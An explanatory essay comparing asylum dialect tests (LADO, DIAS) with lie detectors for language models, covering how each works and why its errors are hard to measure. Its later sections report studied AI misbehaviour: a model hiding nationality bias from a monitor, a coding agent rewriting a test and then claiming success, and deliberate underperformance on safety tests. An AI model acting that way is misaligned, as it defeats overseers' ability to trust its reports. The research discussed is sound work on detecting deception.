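# Validating automated judgments of credibility and deception when the truth is rarely known

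## How origin tests and AI lie detectors work, and why their errors are hard to see

Language analysis for the determination of origin (LADO) assesses an asylum seeker's speech to test whether the person comes from where they say. Governments have used it since the early 1990s, mostly when an applicant has no passport. Since 2017, Germany's asylum office, the Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge (BAMF), has also used dialect-recognition software called DIAS for this purpose. A much newer group of tools is meant to detect when a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, is stating something it believes to be false. The two fields have little to do with each other in practice, but both rarely have ground truth, meaning the correct answer for a case established independently of the tool. Without it, nobody can count the tool's mistakes.

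Sometimes speech is the main evidence in a claim. *Language Analysis for the Determination of Origin (LADO)* (Matras, 2023) describes a young man who sought asylum in Britain and said he came from a Syrian village two kilometres from the Iraqi border. He spoke Kurmanji, the northern form of Kurdish, which people on both sides of that border speak much the same way. He was eight when the civil war broke out and his family moved to a refugee camp in Iraq. He later worked in Iraq and tried to return to Syria before he came to the UK.

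Sprakab, a Swedish company that analyses speech for governments, found features of northern Iraqi Kurmanji and no clear influence of Arabic in the man's recording, and concluded that he was not plausibly Syrian. Its report gave about a dozen examples. The report's author knew neither Kurdish nor Arabic, and the native speaker who supplied the "expected" forms came from Armenia and had never visited Syria. A second analysis, prepared for the appeal, found *vêrê* for "here", which points to Iraq, but also *diya min* for "my mother", which is more likely in Syria, and several Arabic loanwords. The tribunal accepted that this mixture fitted the life the man had described. Matras, the linguist who recounts the case, writes such counter-analyses himself, so his account is not neutral. The tribunal's preference for one analysis over the other also does not establish where the man grew up.

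### Why a wrong result usually goes unnoticed

Many asylum seekers have no papers. *When Your Voice Becomes Evidence* (Vallorani, 2026) points out that they may have lost them while fleeing, had them confiscated or destroyed, or never been issued any. Asylum offices reserve language tests for these people. The Home Office's *Language analysis* (2026), the guidance for British caseworkers, forbids a test where reliable documents already prove the claimed nationality. BAMF's *Identitätsfeststellung* (2024), the German service instruction on establishing identity, drops the dialect test where the record of a visa issued for Europe has already settled who the applicant is. So officials do not run the tests in the cases that could show whether the results are right.

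The decision rarely reveals the truth either. A refused applicant may appeal, leave, disappear or be deported, and nobody routinely tells the analyst what happened. The Institute of Race Relations' *Language testing of asylum claimants*, by a campaign group, argues that states often deport people to the country the analysis named, so a mistaken analysis sends them somewhere they do not come from. When an analysis supports a false claim, the error is even harder to detect, because the applicant has every reason to say nothing. Under the published British guidance, a central team stores the reports and test results, but the guidance includes no step for checking later which were right.

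These errors come to light mainly on appeal. The Independent's *Sprakab agency misled Home Office over checks on asylum-seekers* describes a Somali man in Sweden who said he came from Afgooye in the south. A Sprakab analyst placed him in the more peaceful north. A tribunal in Gothenburg disagreed, and the migration board later let him stay. Matras reports that his team wrote counter-analyses for several dozen British appeals and that, as far as anyone knows, the courts allowed every one.

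That record is evidence that serious mistakes happen, but poor evidence of how often they happen. These applicants had found a lawyer and an expert willing to take the case, and an expert is more likely to take a case where the first report looks weak. Statisticians call the resulting bias selective verification, which means that the truth is established only for some cases, and those cases are not a random sample.

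For a long time, official evaluations did not examine error at all. When the Home Office piloted language analysis in 2001, it called the method a valuable aid. According to the University of Essex, it based that verdict on the method's effect in asylum cases, with barely any research behind it. Fifteen years later, *LADO An Investigative Study* (Wilson, 2016) still found direct empirical research scarce. Interpreters at asylum interviews often give an informal opinion on where an applicant comes from, but this is no better than formal analysis. *CELIA*, from the Dutch immigration service (IND), describes such opinions as known to contain errors and biases, with no mechanism for correcting them.

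### A language analysis, step by step

According to Manzotti's *A European language detection software to determine asylum seekers’ country of origin*, the EU's asylum agency (EUAA) reported in 2022 that Austria, Denmark, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Romania, Sweden and Switzerland used LADO, and that Croatia, Greece, Malta, Poland, Portugal and Slovakia were considering it. The agency has also published a feasibility study on helping national offices with these assessments. Britain, which updated its guidance in August 2026, also uses LADO, but selectively. A Home Office study of two periods in 2008 and 2009 found that only a small proportion of asylum cases involved language analysis.

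In Britain, an officer needs a specific reason to doubt a claimant's origin before a language test can go ahead, for instance that the claimant speaks the main language of the claimed region badly or cannot name villages near home. A senior caseworker must then authorise the test. The change log on the web page for UK Visas and Immigration's *Language analysis* (2013) shows that the Home Office dropped the consent requirement in October 2025. No law compels a claimant to take part, but an officer may treat an unexplained refusal as an attempt to conceal information.

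The officer then connects the claimant by video call to an analyst from The Big Word, the supplier since April 2025, for a recorded interview in the claimant's language. The officer gives the analyst a reference number instead of a name. According to the guidance, the interview usually lasts 20 to 30 minutes, but officers read claimants a script that gives the length as 15 to 20. Dutch interviews last about an hour, and an official conducts them through an interpreter who has no part in the assessment.

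In the interviews Matras has examined, interviewers ask about family, work, food, festivals and surroundings, but not about the reasons for seeking asylum. He complains that such questions tend to draw one-word answers, such as the names of dishes or singers, when an analyst needs a story to hear tenses, subordinate clauses and verb agreement.

About half an hour after the call, the British officer receives a preliminary verdict that the speech is consistent with the claim, inconsistent with it, or neither. The supplier describes this verdict as a holistic impression that lacks the foundation of a full report, and asylum decisions may not mention it. The officer may still put it to the claimant immediately and base further questions on it.

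For the full analysis, the analyst listens to the recording again and lists observations, normally grouped under sounds, word forms, sentence structure and vocabulary. Some reports add cultural knowledge. Each observation compares a form in the recording with the form expected from the claimed place. Matras gives an example from Arabic. Speakers in Egypt, much of North Africa and the southern Levant say *miš* for "not" in phrases like "not hungry", while Syrians and Iraqis say *mu*. Frequent use of *miš* is therefore evidence against Syria, but it is consistent with Egypt, Palestine and several other places. If the same speaker also has a hard *g* where most other Arabic speakers have a *j*-like sound, that rules out Palestine and makes Egypt the likely origin. On this view, the analyst needs the combination of features, because *miš* alone, however often it occurs, would not show that someone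 is Egyptian.

A linguist then reviews the analyst's notes and signs the report. The oldest dispute in the field is over who these two people should be. In 2004 a group of linguists published guidelines calling for qualified linguists to write the reports, on the grounds that speaking a language is not the same as being able to analyse it. In 2009 the international association for forensic phonetics endorsed using educated native speakers supervised by a linguist. Matras found that at Sprakab and at Verified, the firm the Home Office contracted in 2015, the native speaker made the judgements and the linguist who signed the report usually did not know the language. Measuring accuracy therefore requires testing the pair and their working routine, because a good score for native speakers listening alone would not necessarily apply to the pair.

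The report ends with a grade. British reports rate the speech as "highly likely", "likely", "unlikely" or "highly unlikely" to align with the claimed language community, with a middle grade for cases the supplier can neither confirm nor refute. If the claim fails, the report then assesses an alternative origin. According to Matras, Verified instead weighed every claim against a fixed alternative, Egypt for Arabic speakers who said they were Syrian and Iraq for Kurdish speakers. He also describes a Verified report that listed most of the observed forms as consistent with the applicant's account but still concluded that the speech was more likely inconsistent with it. The firm gave no rule for deriving the grade from the list. The Home Office forbids officers to decide a claim on the language report alone, and British tribunals have repeatedly criticised the reports they have seen.

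### DIAS, step by step

In Germany, the DIAS software analyzes an applicant's speech first, and a human analyst rarely follows up. BAMF's instruction provides for using DIAS when a person registers or files the claim, before the asylum hearing. It covers applicants aged 14 and over who cannot show a valid passport or other identity document, or whose statements or papers raise doubts. They must also speak, or claim to speak, one of the varieties the software can handle: Maghrebi, Egyptian, Iraqi, Levantine or Gulf Arabic, Dari (spoken in Afghanistan) or Persian. According to Verfassungsblog's *Where Are You Really From?* (2026), the legal basis is Section 16(1) of the German Asylum Act, which lets the office record an applicant's speech to determine the country or region of origin. Manzotti adds that the office must inform the person beforehand, and that BAMF also relies on applicants' general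 duty to cooperate under Section 15.

BAMF's *Sprach- und Dialekterkennung DIAS Release 3.1* (2022), a tutorial for its staff, shows how to use the system. The officer types the file number into a web page, and the system rings the office telephone. An interpreter passes the instructions on to the applicant, who takes the receiver after the tone and describes a picture in their own language for two to three minutes. The officer ends the recording with the hash key and waits on the line for the result. The screen also shows grades for the quality of the recording, including how much speech it contains and how loud the speech is relative to the noise. If either falls short, the officer repeats the recording. The officer then sends the report to the applicant's case file with one click.

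Verfassungsblog names three techniques inside the software: i-vectors, phoneme statistics and an analysis of syntax. BAMF has disclosed little about how they fit together, but the first two are standard in speech technology. An i-vector is a list of numbers, usually a few hundred, that sums up how one recording differs from speech in general. To compute it, a program cuts the recording into slices of a few hundredths of a second and measures how the sound energy in each slice spreads across low and high frequencies. It compares the slices with a background model of average speech, which sorts possible sounds into clusters. In each cluster this speaker's slices lie a little to one side of the average. The method writes all these shifts together as

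M = m + Tw

where m is the average position of all the clusters, M is their position in this recording, T is a fixed matrix that describes the main ways in which recordings differ from one another, and w is the i-vector. Nothing in the formula is specific to dialect. Two recordings also differ because of the speakers' voices and ages and the telephone line, and all of that goes into w as well, so a later stage of the program has to learn which part of the difference belongs to dialect.

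A phoneme is a sound that distinguishes one word from another, like the *p* and *b* of "pin" and "bin". To compute phoneme statistics, the program turns the speech into a string of phonemes and counts how often each one, or each short sequence, occurs. The Egyptian hard *g* would show up as a high count for one phoneme and a low count for another.

DIAS then compares the sample with stored models, which are statistical summaries of many recordings in each dialect. BAMF built them from its own data and from purchased collections, chiefly from the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania, although Vallorani objects that the provenance of most of the databases remains undisclosed. The result is a set of percentages. Verfassungsblog gives as an example 85% Gulf, 10% Levantine and 5% Maghrebi Arabic. If the software always divides 100% among the dialects it has models for,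 as the example suggests, then a person who speaks something else, or a mixture, also receives a set of percentages, and these may look just as definite. Nor does 85% in such a report mean that reports of this kind are right 85% of the time. Only a test on speakers of known origin could show that. (By coincidence BAMF gives a recognition rate of up to 85% for the software as a whole.)

If the software's results point to a country other than the one the applicant stated, BAMF instructs the officer to raise the contradiction at the hearing and let the applicant respond. It also warns against any blanket ranking of the results. The federal government has said that the results give only an indication and can neither confirm nor refute a stated origin, while BAMF's instruction describes the software as an aid to verifying or falsifying the country of origin. A human expert does a full analysis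 only after the hearing, if serious doubts remain, and BAMF restricts this to exceptional cases such as those involving criminal offenders, people in detention, security concerns or court orders.

After reading the report or holding the hearing, the officer ticks one of two boxes in the file to record whether the report supports the applicant's statements. These ticks cannot serve as ground truth for measuring the accuracy of DIAS, although there must be a large number of them by now. An officer who has read the report's percentages, and has questioned the applicant because of them, is no longer an independent check on them.

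Other countries may follow Germany in using an automatic tool. The IND leads CELIA, a European project developing one for Arabic, which will not be used in real cases before 2028. The IND distinguishes between a fast "indication", which an officer should use only to decide whether to look further, and a full "analysis", and it considers only the analysis fit to support a refusal.

### Lie detectors for language models

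Like origin tests, lie detectors for language models are meant to establish whether a statement matches a fact that nobody can inspect directly. Here the fact is what the model believes. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, uses a common definition under which a model lies when it makes a false statement while believing it to be false. The study compares three main kinds of detector.

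The first kind is the activation probe. A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens, and each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small classifier trained to distinguish lying from honesty using these numbers. To train one version, the Apollo probe, Cooney and colleagues paired simple factual statements with instructions to be honest or to deceive. They cut each statement short, recorded one layer's activations at its last few remaining tokens, and fitted the classifier to the difference between the honest and deceptive cases. The probe's score for an answer is the average of its scores for every token outside the written reasoning. The researchers set the cut-off so that the probe would flag 1% of answers to ordinary, harmless requests.

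A second approach is to question the model after it has answered. One version asks 50 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the suspected lie, measures how strongly the model favours "yes" over "no" on each, and gives the 50 numbers to a classifier. The assumption is that a model that has just lied answers even irrelevant questions a little differently. Cooney and colleagues also built a more direct version, which they call Did-You-Lie. It asks the model whether it lied in its last message, and a probe reads the activations at the moment of the "yes" or "no". The probe's training examples include models instructed to lie and then confess, and others instructed to lie and then deny it, so the probe does not depend on a truthful reply.

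The third detector is another language model. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a judge model can read that reasoning alongside the answer. Cooney and colleagues gave the judge the whole transcript except for the opening instructions, which might have contained an order to lie. The judge rated its confidence that the model was lying from 0 to 10, and the researchers counted 8 or more as a lie, a cut-off they chose by rule of thumb. Of the three kinds of detector, this one is most like a LADO analyst because it points to passages that a human can check, whereas a probe, like DIAS, returns a score. The judge fails if the model being judged leaves the decisive step out of its written reasoning.

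Researchers have a large advantage over asylum offices because they can order a model to lie and then check whether the detector flags it. But Cooney and colleagues write that there are no real examples to test on of the lies that would matter most, those of a highly capable model with aims of its own. They also point out that the testing is circular, because certifying that a test model believes the opposite of what it says requires a way of reading its beliefs, which is itself a kind of lie detection.

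### Counting errors

The possible outcomes for all these tools fit in the same small table. As in medicine, a positive result is the unwelcome one, a finding that the claimed origin is not supported or that the model is lying.

| | Tool flags the case (positive result) | Tool does not flag the case |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim is false, or model is lying** | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN) |
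| **Claim is true, or model is honest** | False positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

Sensitivity, or the true positive rate, is the share of false claims or lies that the tool flags: TP / (TP + FN). Specificity is the share of true claims or honest answers that it leaves unflagged: TN / (TN + FP). One minus the specificity is the false positive rate, the chance that an honest subject is flagged. The base rate is the share of false claims or lies among all the cases the tool assesses: (TP + FN) divided by the total. The table has no cell for the middle grade of a language report, inconclusive, so anyone who tests LADO must decide whether to leave those cases out or count them as unflagged, and must state the choice.

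An asylum office that simply runs its tool sees only how many people the tool flags and how many it doesn't. Suppose the tool tests 1,000 people and flags 270. If 100 of the claims were false and the tool has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, it caught 90 false claims and wrongly flagged 180 honest people. If 400 were false and the tool has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95%, it caught 240 and wrongly flagged 30. Both scenarios produce 270 flags, so the office can't tell them apart without ground truth for at least some of the cases, or assumptions strong enough to replace it.

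Two further measures each reduce the table to one number. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, and for a yes-or-no judgement 0.5 is chance. It does not change with the mix of lies and honest answers in the test set, so it is convenient for comparing studies, but it does not show how many flags in a real caseload are correct. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, applies to tools that give a score. It is the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer, and 0.5 is again chance. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it can be high even when a tool's cut-off is in the wrong place. When Cooney and colleagues tested the Apollo probe on models they had trained to lie, its median AUROC was 0.75 and its median balanced accuracy was 0.52. The probe still tended to rank lies above honest answers,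 but the cut-off carried over from ordinary requests separated them hardly better than chance.

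## Defining what a positive result is supposed to mean

Evaluators have to decide what a positive result means before they can count a tool's errors, and the people who use these tools often want to know something the tool does not measure. *Duly verified?* (Matras, 2018) describes a 17-year-old who said that he grew up near Damascus, left Syria at 13, lived in Egypt for two years and now shared a flat with an Egyptian. In his language interview he pronounced "you bring" with the hard Egyptian *g*, then immediately corrected himself to the Syrian form. An analyst who reports Egyptian features in his speech is right, but an officer who takes the report as proof that he is Egyptian may be wrong. Whether the report counts as a success or an error therefore depends on whether it is tested as a claim about his speech or about his origin.

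### Four claims about a speaker

A finding against an asylum seeker can mean that the person does not speak the dialect of the place they say they are from, that they did not grow up there, that they are not a national of that country, or that they are lying. A recording of their speech is direct evidence only about the dialect. The other three claims need further assumptions, and each needs its own kind of ground truth.

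| Claim | What could establish it independently of the tool |
|---|---|
| Dialect spoken | Comparison with recordings of people known to come from the place |
| Place of socialisation | School or residence records, people who knew the speaker as a child |
| Nationality | A passport or an entry in a civil register |
| Honesty | An admission, or proof that the person knew the account was untrue |

Nineteen linguists distinguished socialisation from nationality in the Language and National Origin Group's *Guidelines for the use of language analysis* (2004). By socialisation they meant the place or places where someone learned how to be a member of a local society, which leaves strong traces in speech. Nationality is a bureaucratic status with no necessary connection to language, so the group held that language analysis cannot reliably determine it. A conclusion about socialisation may still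 help an official who also has other evidence.

British practice conflates claims about linguistic origin, nationality and fraud. In its guidance, the Home Office asks analysts for conclusions about "linguistic origin", uses their reports mainly to consider nationality, and adds that the conclusions help to detect fraud. A caseworker, who need not know anything about the language, then decides what the linguistic findings imply about nationality.

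DIAS, the German software, sorts speech into broad dialect groups, some of which span several countries. People speak Levantine Arabic in Syria, Lebanon, Jordan and Palestine, so even a flawless dialect classifier could not tell a Syrian from a Lebanese. For some languages, there may be no clear right answer about which dialect a person speaks. AlgorithmWatch's *The BAMF’s controversial dialect recognition software* quotes Mark Liberman, who directs the consortium that supplies most of the training data, as calling the idea of drawing bright lines between spoken Iranian Persian, Dari and Pashto "probably pretty much hopeless". Liberman does not specialize in these languages, and Pashto is a separate language from the other two. His doubt is most serious for Persian and Dari, which shade into each other.

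### Where the steps between the claims break

People on both sides of a border often speak the same dialect. The Language and National Origin Group notes that ethnic Armenians in Armenia and Azerbaijan speak the same standard Armenian, and that the Hazara minority speaks the same form of Dari in Afghanistan and Pakistan. In such cases, the group wants the analyst to specify in advance which features distinguish speakers from the two sides, and to accept that if there are none, language analysis cannot show which side a speaker comes from.

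Verified, the firm that wrote many of the British reports, did not always do this. Matras reviewed 50 of its reports on people who said they were Syrian. The Home Office had refused all of these people and they had then appealed, so the reports are not a fair sample of the firm's work. All 25 reports on Kurmanji compared *x* with *xw* in words such as *xarin* or *xwarin*, "food". In one case Verified treated the plain *x* as evidence against Syria, relying on a publication that described the speech of one of the publication's co-authors, who comes from Turkey. Among the locations Matras lists from his dialect database, the plain *x* appears in "food" in two of five places in Iraq and four of eight in Syria. Verified's Syrian interviewer used both forms in one sentence.

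Family or minority background can also lead people to speak a language that is not typical of where they come from. Matras describes a 17-year-old from Qamishli in northern Syria who chatted with Verified's interviewer in Kurmanji for about five minutes. The interviewer then told him to speak for a quarter of an hour in his "mother tongue", which in Kurdish is literally "the language of your mother". The boy hesitated, because his mother came from Iraq and had spoken Sorani, another form of Kurdish, to him. The interviewer would not advise him, so he switched to Sorani. Verified reported that he could not speak Kurmanji and that his speech was inconsistent "with certainty" with the claimed community. The Home Office withdrew its refusal once it saw a full transcript. Verified had identified the language of the recording correctly, but the boy had also grown up speaking Kurmanji.

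Migration adds new features to a person's speech. Matras found distinctively Egyptian forms in 11 of the 25 Arabic recordings, and at least five of the Arabic speakers said they had left Syria by the age of 14 and then lived in Egypt for years. One of them, who said he was from Aleppo and had moved at 13, mixed Syrian and Egyptian negation and stressed the word for "school" both ways. The firm Verified noted the Syrian features but favoured Egypt as his origin. A first tribunal agreed, but a higher one overturned the decision because the firm's report had not explained why years in Egypt could not account for the Egyptian forms.

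Honesty is the hardest of these to infer from a recording. Matras accepts that some applicants imitate a dialect, and he lists signs of it. For instance, Syrians negate nouns and adjectives with *mu* and verbs with *ma*, so someone who says *mu* before a verb is probably trying to sound Syrian and overusing the form. The teenager from near Damascus did this. He may have been an Egyptian imitating a Syrian accent, but he could equally have been a Syrian who had picked up Egyptian habits over two years and knew that the interviewer expected him to sound Syrian. Either would have had reason to try to sound Syrian, so the misplaced *mu* doesn't show whether he was lying. The absence of such signs doesn't show honesty either, since a liar from the next village across the border has no need to imitate the dialect.

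### The dispute over two hypotheses

Verified treats the speaker's claimed community and an alternative it chooses as two competing hypotheses, and usually one native speaker assesses each. Matras objects that this assigns every speaker to one of the two, even someone who fits neither because they had a split childhood or come from a third place. He gives the example of a man whose family had moved from Derik, near the Iraqi border, to Qamishli. Verified tested him against Qamishli alone and attributed the features he shared with Derik to Iraq. In Arabic, a formal pronunciation can also be mistaken for an Egyptian one. The standard word for "year" is *sana*, as in Cairo, while Syrians say *sine* in everyday speech, so a nervous Syrian's formal pronunciation counts as evidence for Egypt.

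Matras prefers to start with an open question, such as which Arabic dialect this could be, and to narrow the possibilities by combining features like *miš* and the hard *g*. He then asks whether the result fits the life the applicant has described.

Hoskin, Cambier-Langeveld and Foulkes (2020), in *Improving objectivity, balance and forensic fitness in LAAP*, replied that this amounts to testing one hypothesis, the applicant's own story. (LAAP is another name for LADO.) Their central point comes from forensic science. Evidence that fits a story may fit a rival story just as well, and an expert who never considers the rival cannot say how strong the evidence is. Forensic scientists write the comparison as a likelihood ratio:

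LR = P(speech features | claimed history) / P(speech features | alternative history)

A ratio well above 1 supports the claim, a ratio well below 1 counts against it, and a ratio near 1 means the features don't help.

They are logically right, and the formula also shows where Matras is right. Suppose, with invented figures, that a certain Egyptian feature occurs in the speech of 90% of people raised in Cairo, 2% of Syrians who never left home and 45% of Syrians who spent their teens in Egypt. The feature is then 45 times as likely in someone raised in Cairo as in a Syrian who never left, but only twice as likely as in a Syrian with the history the applicant actually described. The trouble comes from putting the wrong history in the top half of the ratio.

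Hoskin and colleagues would answer that nobody has the 45% figure. Estimating it would require recordings of many people with similar lives, made before and after the move, and such data probably do not exist. Hoskin and colleagues therefore want analysts to test only the primary place of socialisation and to be wary of later influences offered as explanations. But a later influence still affects the recorded speech even if analysts do not test for it. If nobody knows how much two years in Egypt change a teenager's speech, Egyptian features in it should count for little, and the report should often be inconclusive.

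A language analysis cannot refute a personal history that can be amended after the result is known. In a Dutch case, a woman said that she had lived in Syria for 45 years and spoke only Kurmanji. The government's analysis found non-native features in her Kurmanji and suggested that she came from Turkey. The instructions to the counter-expert then included a new possibility, that she "may have spoken Assyrian in her childhood", and the counter-expert used it to explain the foreign accent. An interviewer can prevent this by asking about parents, languages and moves before the recording and keeping a written record of the answers.

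The two sides also disagree about how Verified chooses its alternatives. Matras inferred from the fixed alternatives that the firm chose them for convenience. Hoskin and colleagues, citing the firm's own documents, reply that it forms an alternative only after finding the claim implausible. They criticise that practice too, because a report in the applicant's favour also needs a rival hypothesis. They could not check the reports, because Matras declined to release them, citing confidentiality and Hoskin's former affiliations, and the Home Office did not release them either. Neither side is disinterested, since Matras writes reports for appellants and the affiliations listed for Hoskin and colleagues include the Dutch immigration service. Verified welcomed the reply in a statement on its website, *Language analysis still under strain*, which accuses Matras of "one-eyedness".

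### False statements, lies and strategic deception

Designers of AI lie detectors face a similar choice of target. They can try to detect false statements, lies or strategic deception. A model can make a false statement in good faith, for instance about events after its training data end. A lie is a false statement that the model believes to be false. Strategic deception, the main worry for safety researchers, is an attempt to make someone believe something false in order to bring about some outcome, such as when a model deliberately does badly in a safety test because it expects a poor score to get it released. A detector of false statements would only need to know the right answers, and its results would not show whether the model was honest.

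*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers do not yet have test cases they can confidently label as strategic deception, and describes three ways a label can be wrong.

One error is to mistake a habit for a strategy. A dog that has learned that whining at the door gets it into the garden may whine when it does not need to go out. Its owner forms a false belief, but the dog may have no notion of what the owner believes. A poker player, by contrast, bluffs to influence what the opponent thinks. To tell the two apart, an experimenter changes what the target appears to believe and watches whether the behaviour changes with it. A dog that keeps whining at a plainly sceptical owner is probably acting from habit.

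Researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice. Smith and colleagues doubt that this is deception, since nothing suggests that the model gives those answers to make Alice believe anything. A harder case is a model trained to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which decided on the loans. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model came to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, and the monitor missed it. The model may have planned the concealment, or it may have picked up a habit of harsh wording. Smith and colleagues lean towards habit because the training task was so narrow, but they think further experiments are needed to settle the question.

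Role-play can also be mistaken for deception. MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, includes a prompt that casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified material under the White House. There has been an incident that nobody else knows about, and the President asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded as though writing a thriller, with an agent who snaps to attention, keeps his face calm and gives the President his word that all is well. The MASK procedure labels this response dishonest because it contradicts a fact in the prompt, even though a novelist who writes a lying character isn't deceiving anyone.

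Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would be likely to see the MASK prompts in real use. The larger, newer models judged most of them far less plausible than prompts taken from real applications. When asked who had probably written the MASK prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often named AI safety researchers or machine-learning engineers. Smith and colleagues concede that the question itself may have aroused this suspicion, so the answers do not establish how the model interpreted the scene while it was playing the agent. The stage directions are better evidence because nobody asked for them.

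In another test, a user told Gemma 3, a smaller Google model, that a correct answer to a virology question would help build a bioweapon, and demanded a single letter in reply. Gemma gave a wrong letter and often explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. A model trying to fool the user would be unlikely to add that explanation, so the wrong letter looks more like a refusal given in the required format.

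The remaining problem is that a prompt can change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini, in its opening instructions, that it was Qwen, a model from a different company, and it then said that it was Qwen. This would be a good test case if Gemini still knew what it was, as it normally would, because the researchers know the truth. But when they told it that it could stop role-playing and asked it about itself, it still said it was Qwen. It stopped claiming this only after long questioning with convincing evidence, or under contrived prompts. The same request nearly always ended the role-play in the MASK scenes, and it also worked when the instructions had been to *pretend* to be Qwen. Smith and colleagues conclude that the plain instruction had probably changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case its claim to be Qwen was false but not a lie.

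They reject the simpler explanation that Gemini was just following its instructions, arguing that it would then have followed the "pretend" version just as persistently. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because one of their prompts told the model what to say if a user asked about its background, and a model can follow such an instruction without believing what it says.

### Ways round the labelling problem

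Many researchers try to detect lies instead of strategic deception, because lies are easier to produce and a lie detector would catch much of the deception that matters. It would miss a model that misleads with carefully chosen truths. Smith and colleagues think this approach is worth trying, but it has the same three problems. Training may have taught the Alice model that the right answer changes when Alice asks. Role-play and altered beliefs also make it hard to apply a definition that depends on what the model believes.

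Labels taken from the model's written reasoning seem more reliable. When a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, the label is hard to dispute, and Smith and colleagues regard such labels as sound for current models. But a researcher who relies on the written reasoning has to label every deception the model doesn't write about as honest. A probe could then score perfectly on the test set by responding to words about deceiving, and nobody could tell it from a probe that responds to deception itself. It might then fail on a model that plans without writing the plan down, or that writes it in code.

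Training a chosen belief into a model does not establish what the model believes, because somebody still has to check that the training worked. Agents that act as well as talk offer better evidence. If a coding agent rewrites a test so that it passes and then reports that the code works, its actions contradict its words. Even then, the contradiction may come from a habit that training happened to reward rather than from an intent to deceive.

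One proposal avoids labelling single lies. Two equally capable models play a game in which lying sometimes pays off, and only one of them may consult the detector. Without the detector, each should win half the time, so if the player who has it wins more often, it provides useful information. But in the party game Werewolf, the players who lie are those with the secret role, so a detector could succeed by guessing roles. Current models may also struggle to lie without writing out their reasoning, in which case the player with the detector has to beat an opponent who can read that reasoning.

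### Whether a model has beliefs to contradict

A speaker can lie only if it has beliefs. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) write that researchers who try to infer a model's beliefs from its activations or behaviour have no shared theory of what counts as a belief. Their earlier paper, *Still no lie detector for language models*, criticised the existing measurement techniques. If nothing inside a model counts as a belief, a probe cannot detect lies, and one that separates two sets of transcripts well has learned some other difference between them.

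Smith and colleagues adopt the philosopher Daniel Dennett's practical view that a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as having that belief helps predict what it will do. This works well for animals because an observer can usually guess what an animal wants, such as food or safety, and infer its beliefs from its actions. With a language model, both the wants and the beliefs are uncertain. A chatbot also does little except talk, so when it contradicts itself, there may be no action to show which statement it believes.

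Evidence that models have beliefs in Dennett's sense has grown. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) counts a belief as established when a model answers related questions consistently, and larger models pass that check more often. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin, 2026) found that, for highly capable models, a single number inferred from a model's outputs and read as its degree of belief predicts how it will respond to new prompts. This evidence is a fair answer to the claim that talk of belief is empty for all models. It does not help much with the Qwen case, where the difficulty is knowing which belief the model holds in one particular conversation. The normal way to find out is to question the model, but a model that is keeping up a lie will also lie to the questioner.

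### Putting the claim into words

A target claim that somebody can test has to name the tool and its cut-off, the cases it covers, what a positive result asserts, and the innocent explanations that it excludes. It should also name the evidence that would prove a result wrong. One usable form is this:

> When [tool] puts [sample] from [population] past [cut-off], [state of affairs] holds, rather than [innocent explanations]. [Independent evidence] can show whether this is true. The result is not evidence for or against [further claims].

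For a dialect tool, with an invented cut-off and age, the claim might read:

> The software is used on two-minute telephone recordings of adults who say they lived in western Syria until at least the age of 12. A score below 20% for Levantine Arabic means that the speaker grew up mainly among speakers of another dialect and did not pick up that dialect later abroad. School or residence records can show whether this is true. The result does not measure nationality or honesty.

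A test of this claim needs to include Syrians who later lived in Egypt, because the tool is most likely to flag them wrongly. Under this claim, the tool makes no mistake if it does not flag a man from Beirut who falsely says he is Syrian. An asylum office would need other evidence to catch him.

For a probe:

A positive result, where the probe's average score for an answer is above the cut-off, is supposed to mean that the model has asserted something it still believes to be false in that conversation, and is not mistaken, writing fiction or accepting a premise from its instructions. Evaluators can check this by asking the model rephrased questions, both in a neutral conversation and in the same conversation after telling it to drop any role. The result does not show what the model hoped to achieve.

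The check by questioning fails for a model that lies persistently, so the evidence would have to come from the model's actions. The check works for easier cases. Under this wording, the secret agent's assurance to the President is fiction, and Gemini's statement that it is Qwen is probably an accepted premise. A probe that flags neither statement is correct, but it would be scored as missing two lies on a test set that labels both as lies.

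## Testing language analysts and dialect software on speakers of known origin

The direct way to check a target claim is to find speakers with a documented background, hide that background from the analyst or the software, and count the mistakes. Hardly anyone has done this for origin tests. For human analysts, the evidence is mainly one small listening experiment and a set of old Dutch asylum cases in which the true origin became known later. For DIAS, the evidence is a few percentages without a published study to support them.

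### Seven voices speaking English

Wilson ran the listening experiment for a master's dissertation in 2009, and Foulkes and Wilson published revised results in 2011. According to Wilson's later thesis, 42 people listened online to seven voices speaking English, five from Ghana and two from Nigeria. They judged whether each speaker was using Ghanaian English on a five-step scale with "unsure" in the middle, and could type in their reasons. Although asylum offices have no special need for Ghanaian English, Wilson chose it because linguists had described it fairly well and speakers were easy to recruit.

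The listeners were Ghanaians with no training in linguistics, British linguistics undergraduates, phoneticians, and practising LADO analysts. Everyone except the Ghanaians received a three-page description of Ghanaian pronunciation. The Ghanaians were right 86% of the time and the LADO analysts 50%. With "unsure" answers excluded, the phoneticians scored 81%, not significantly different from the Ghanaians, while the LADO analysts scored 55%, significantly below both groups. The undergraduates scored 68%.

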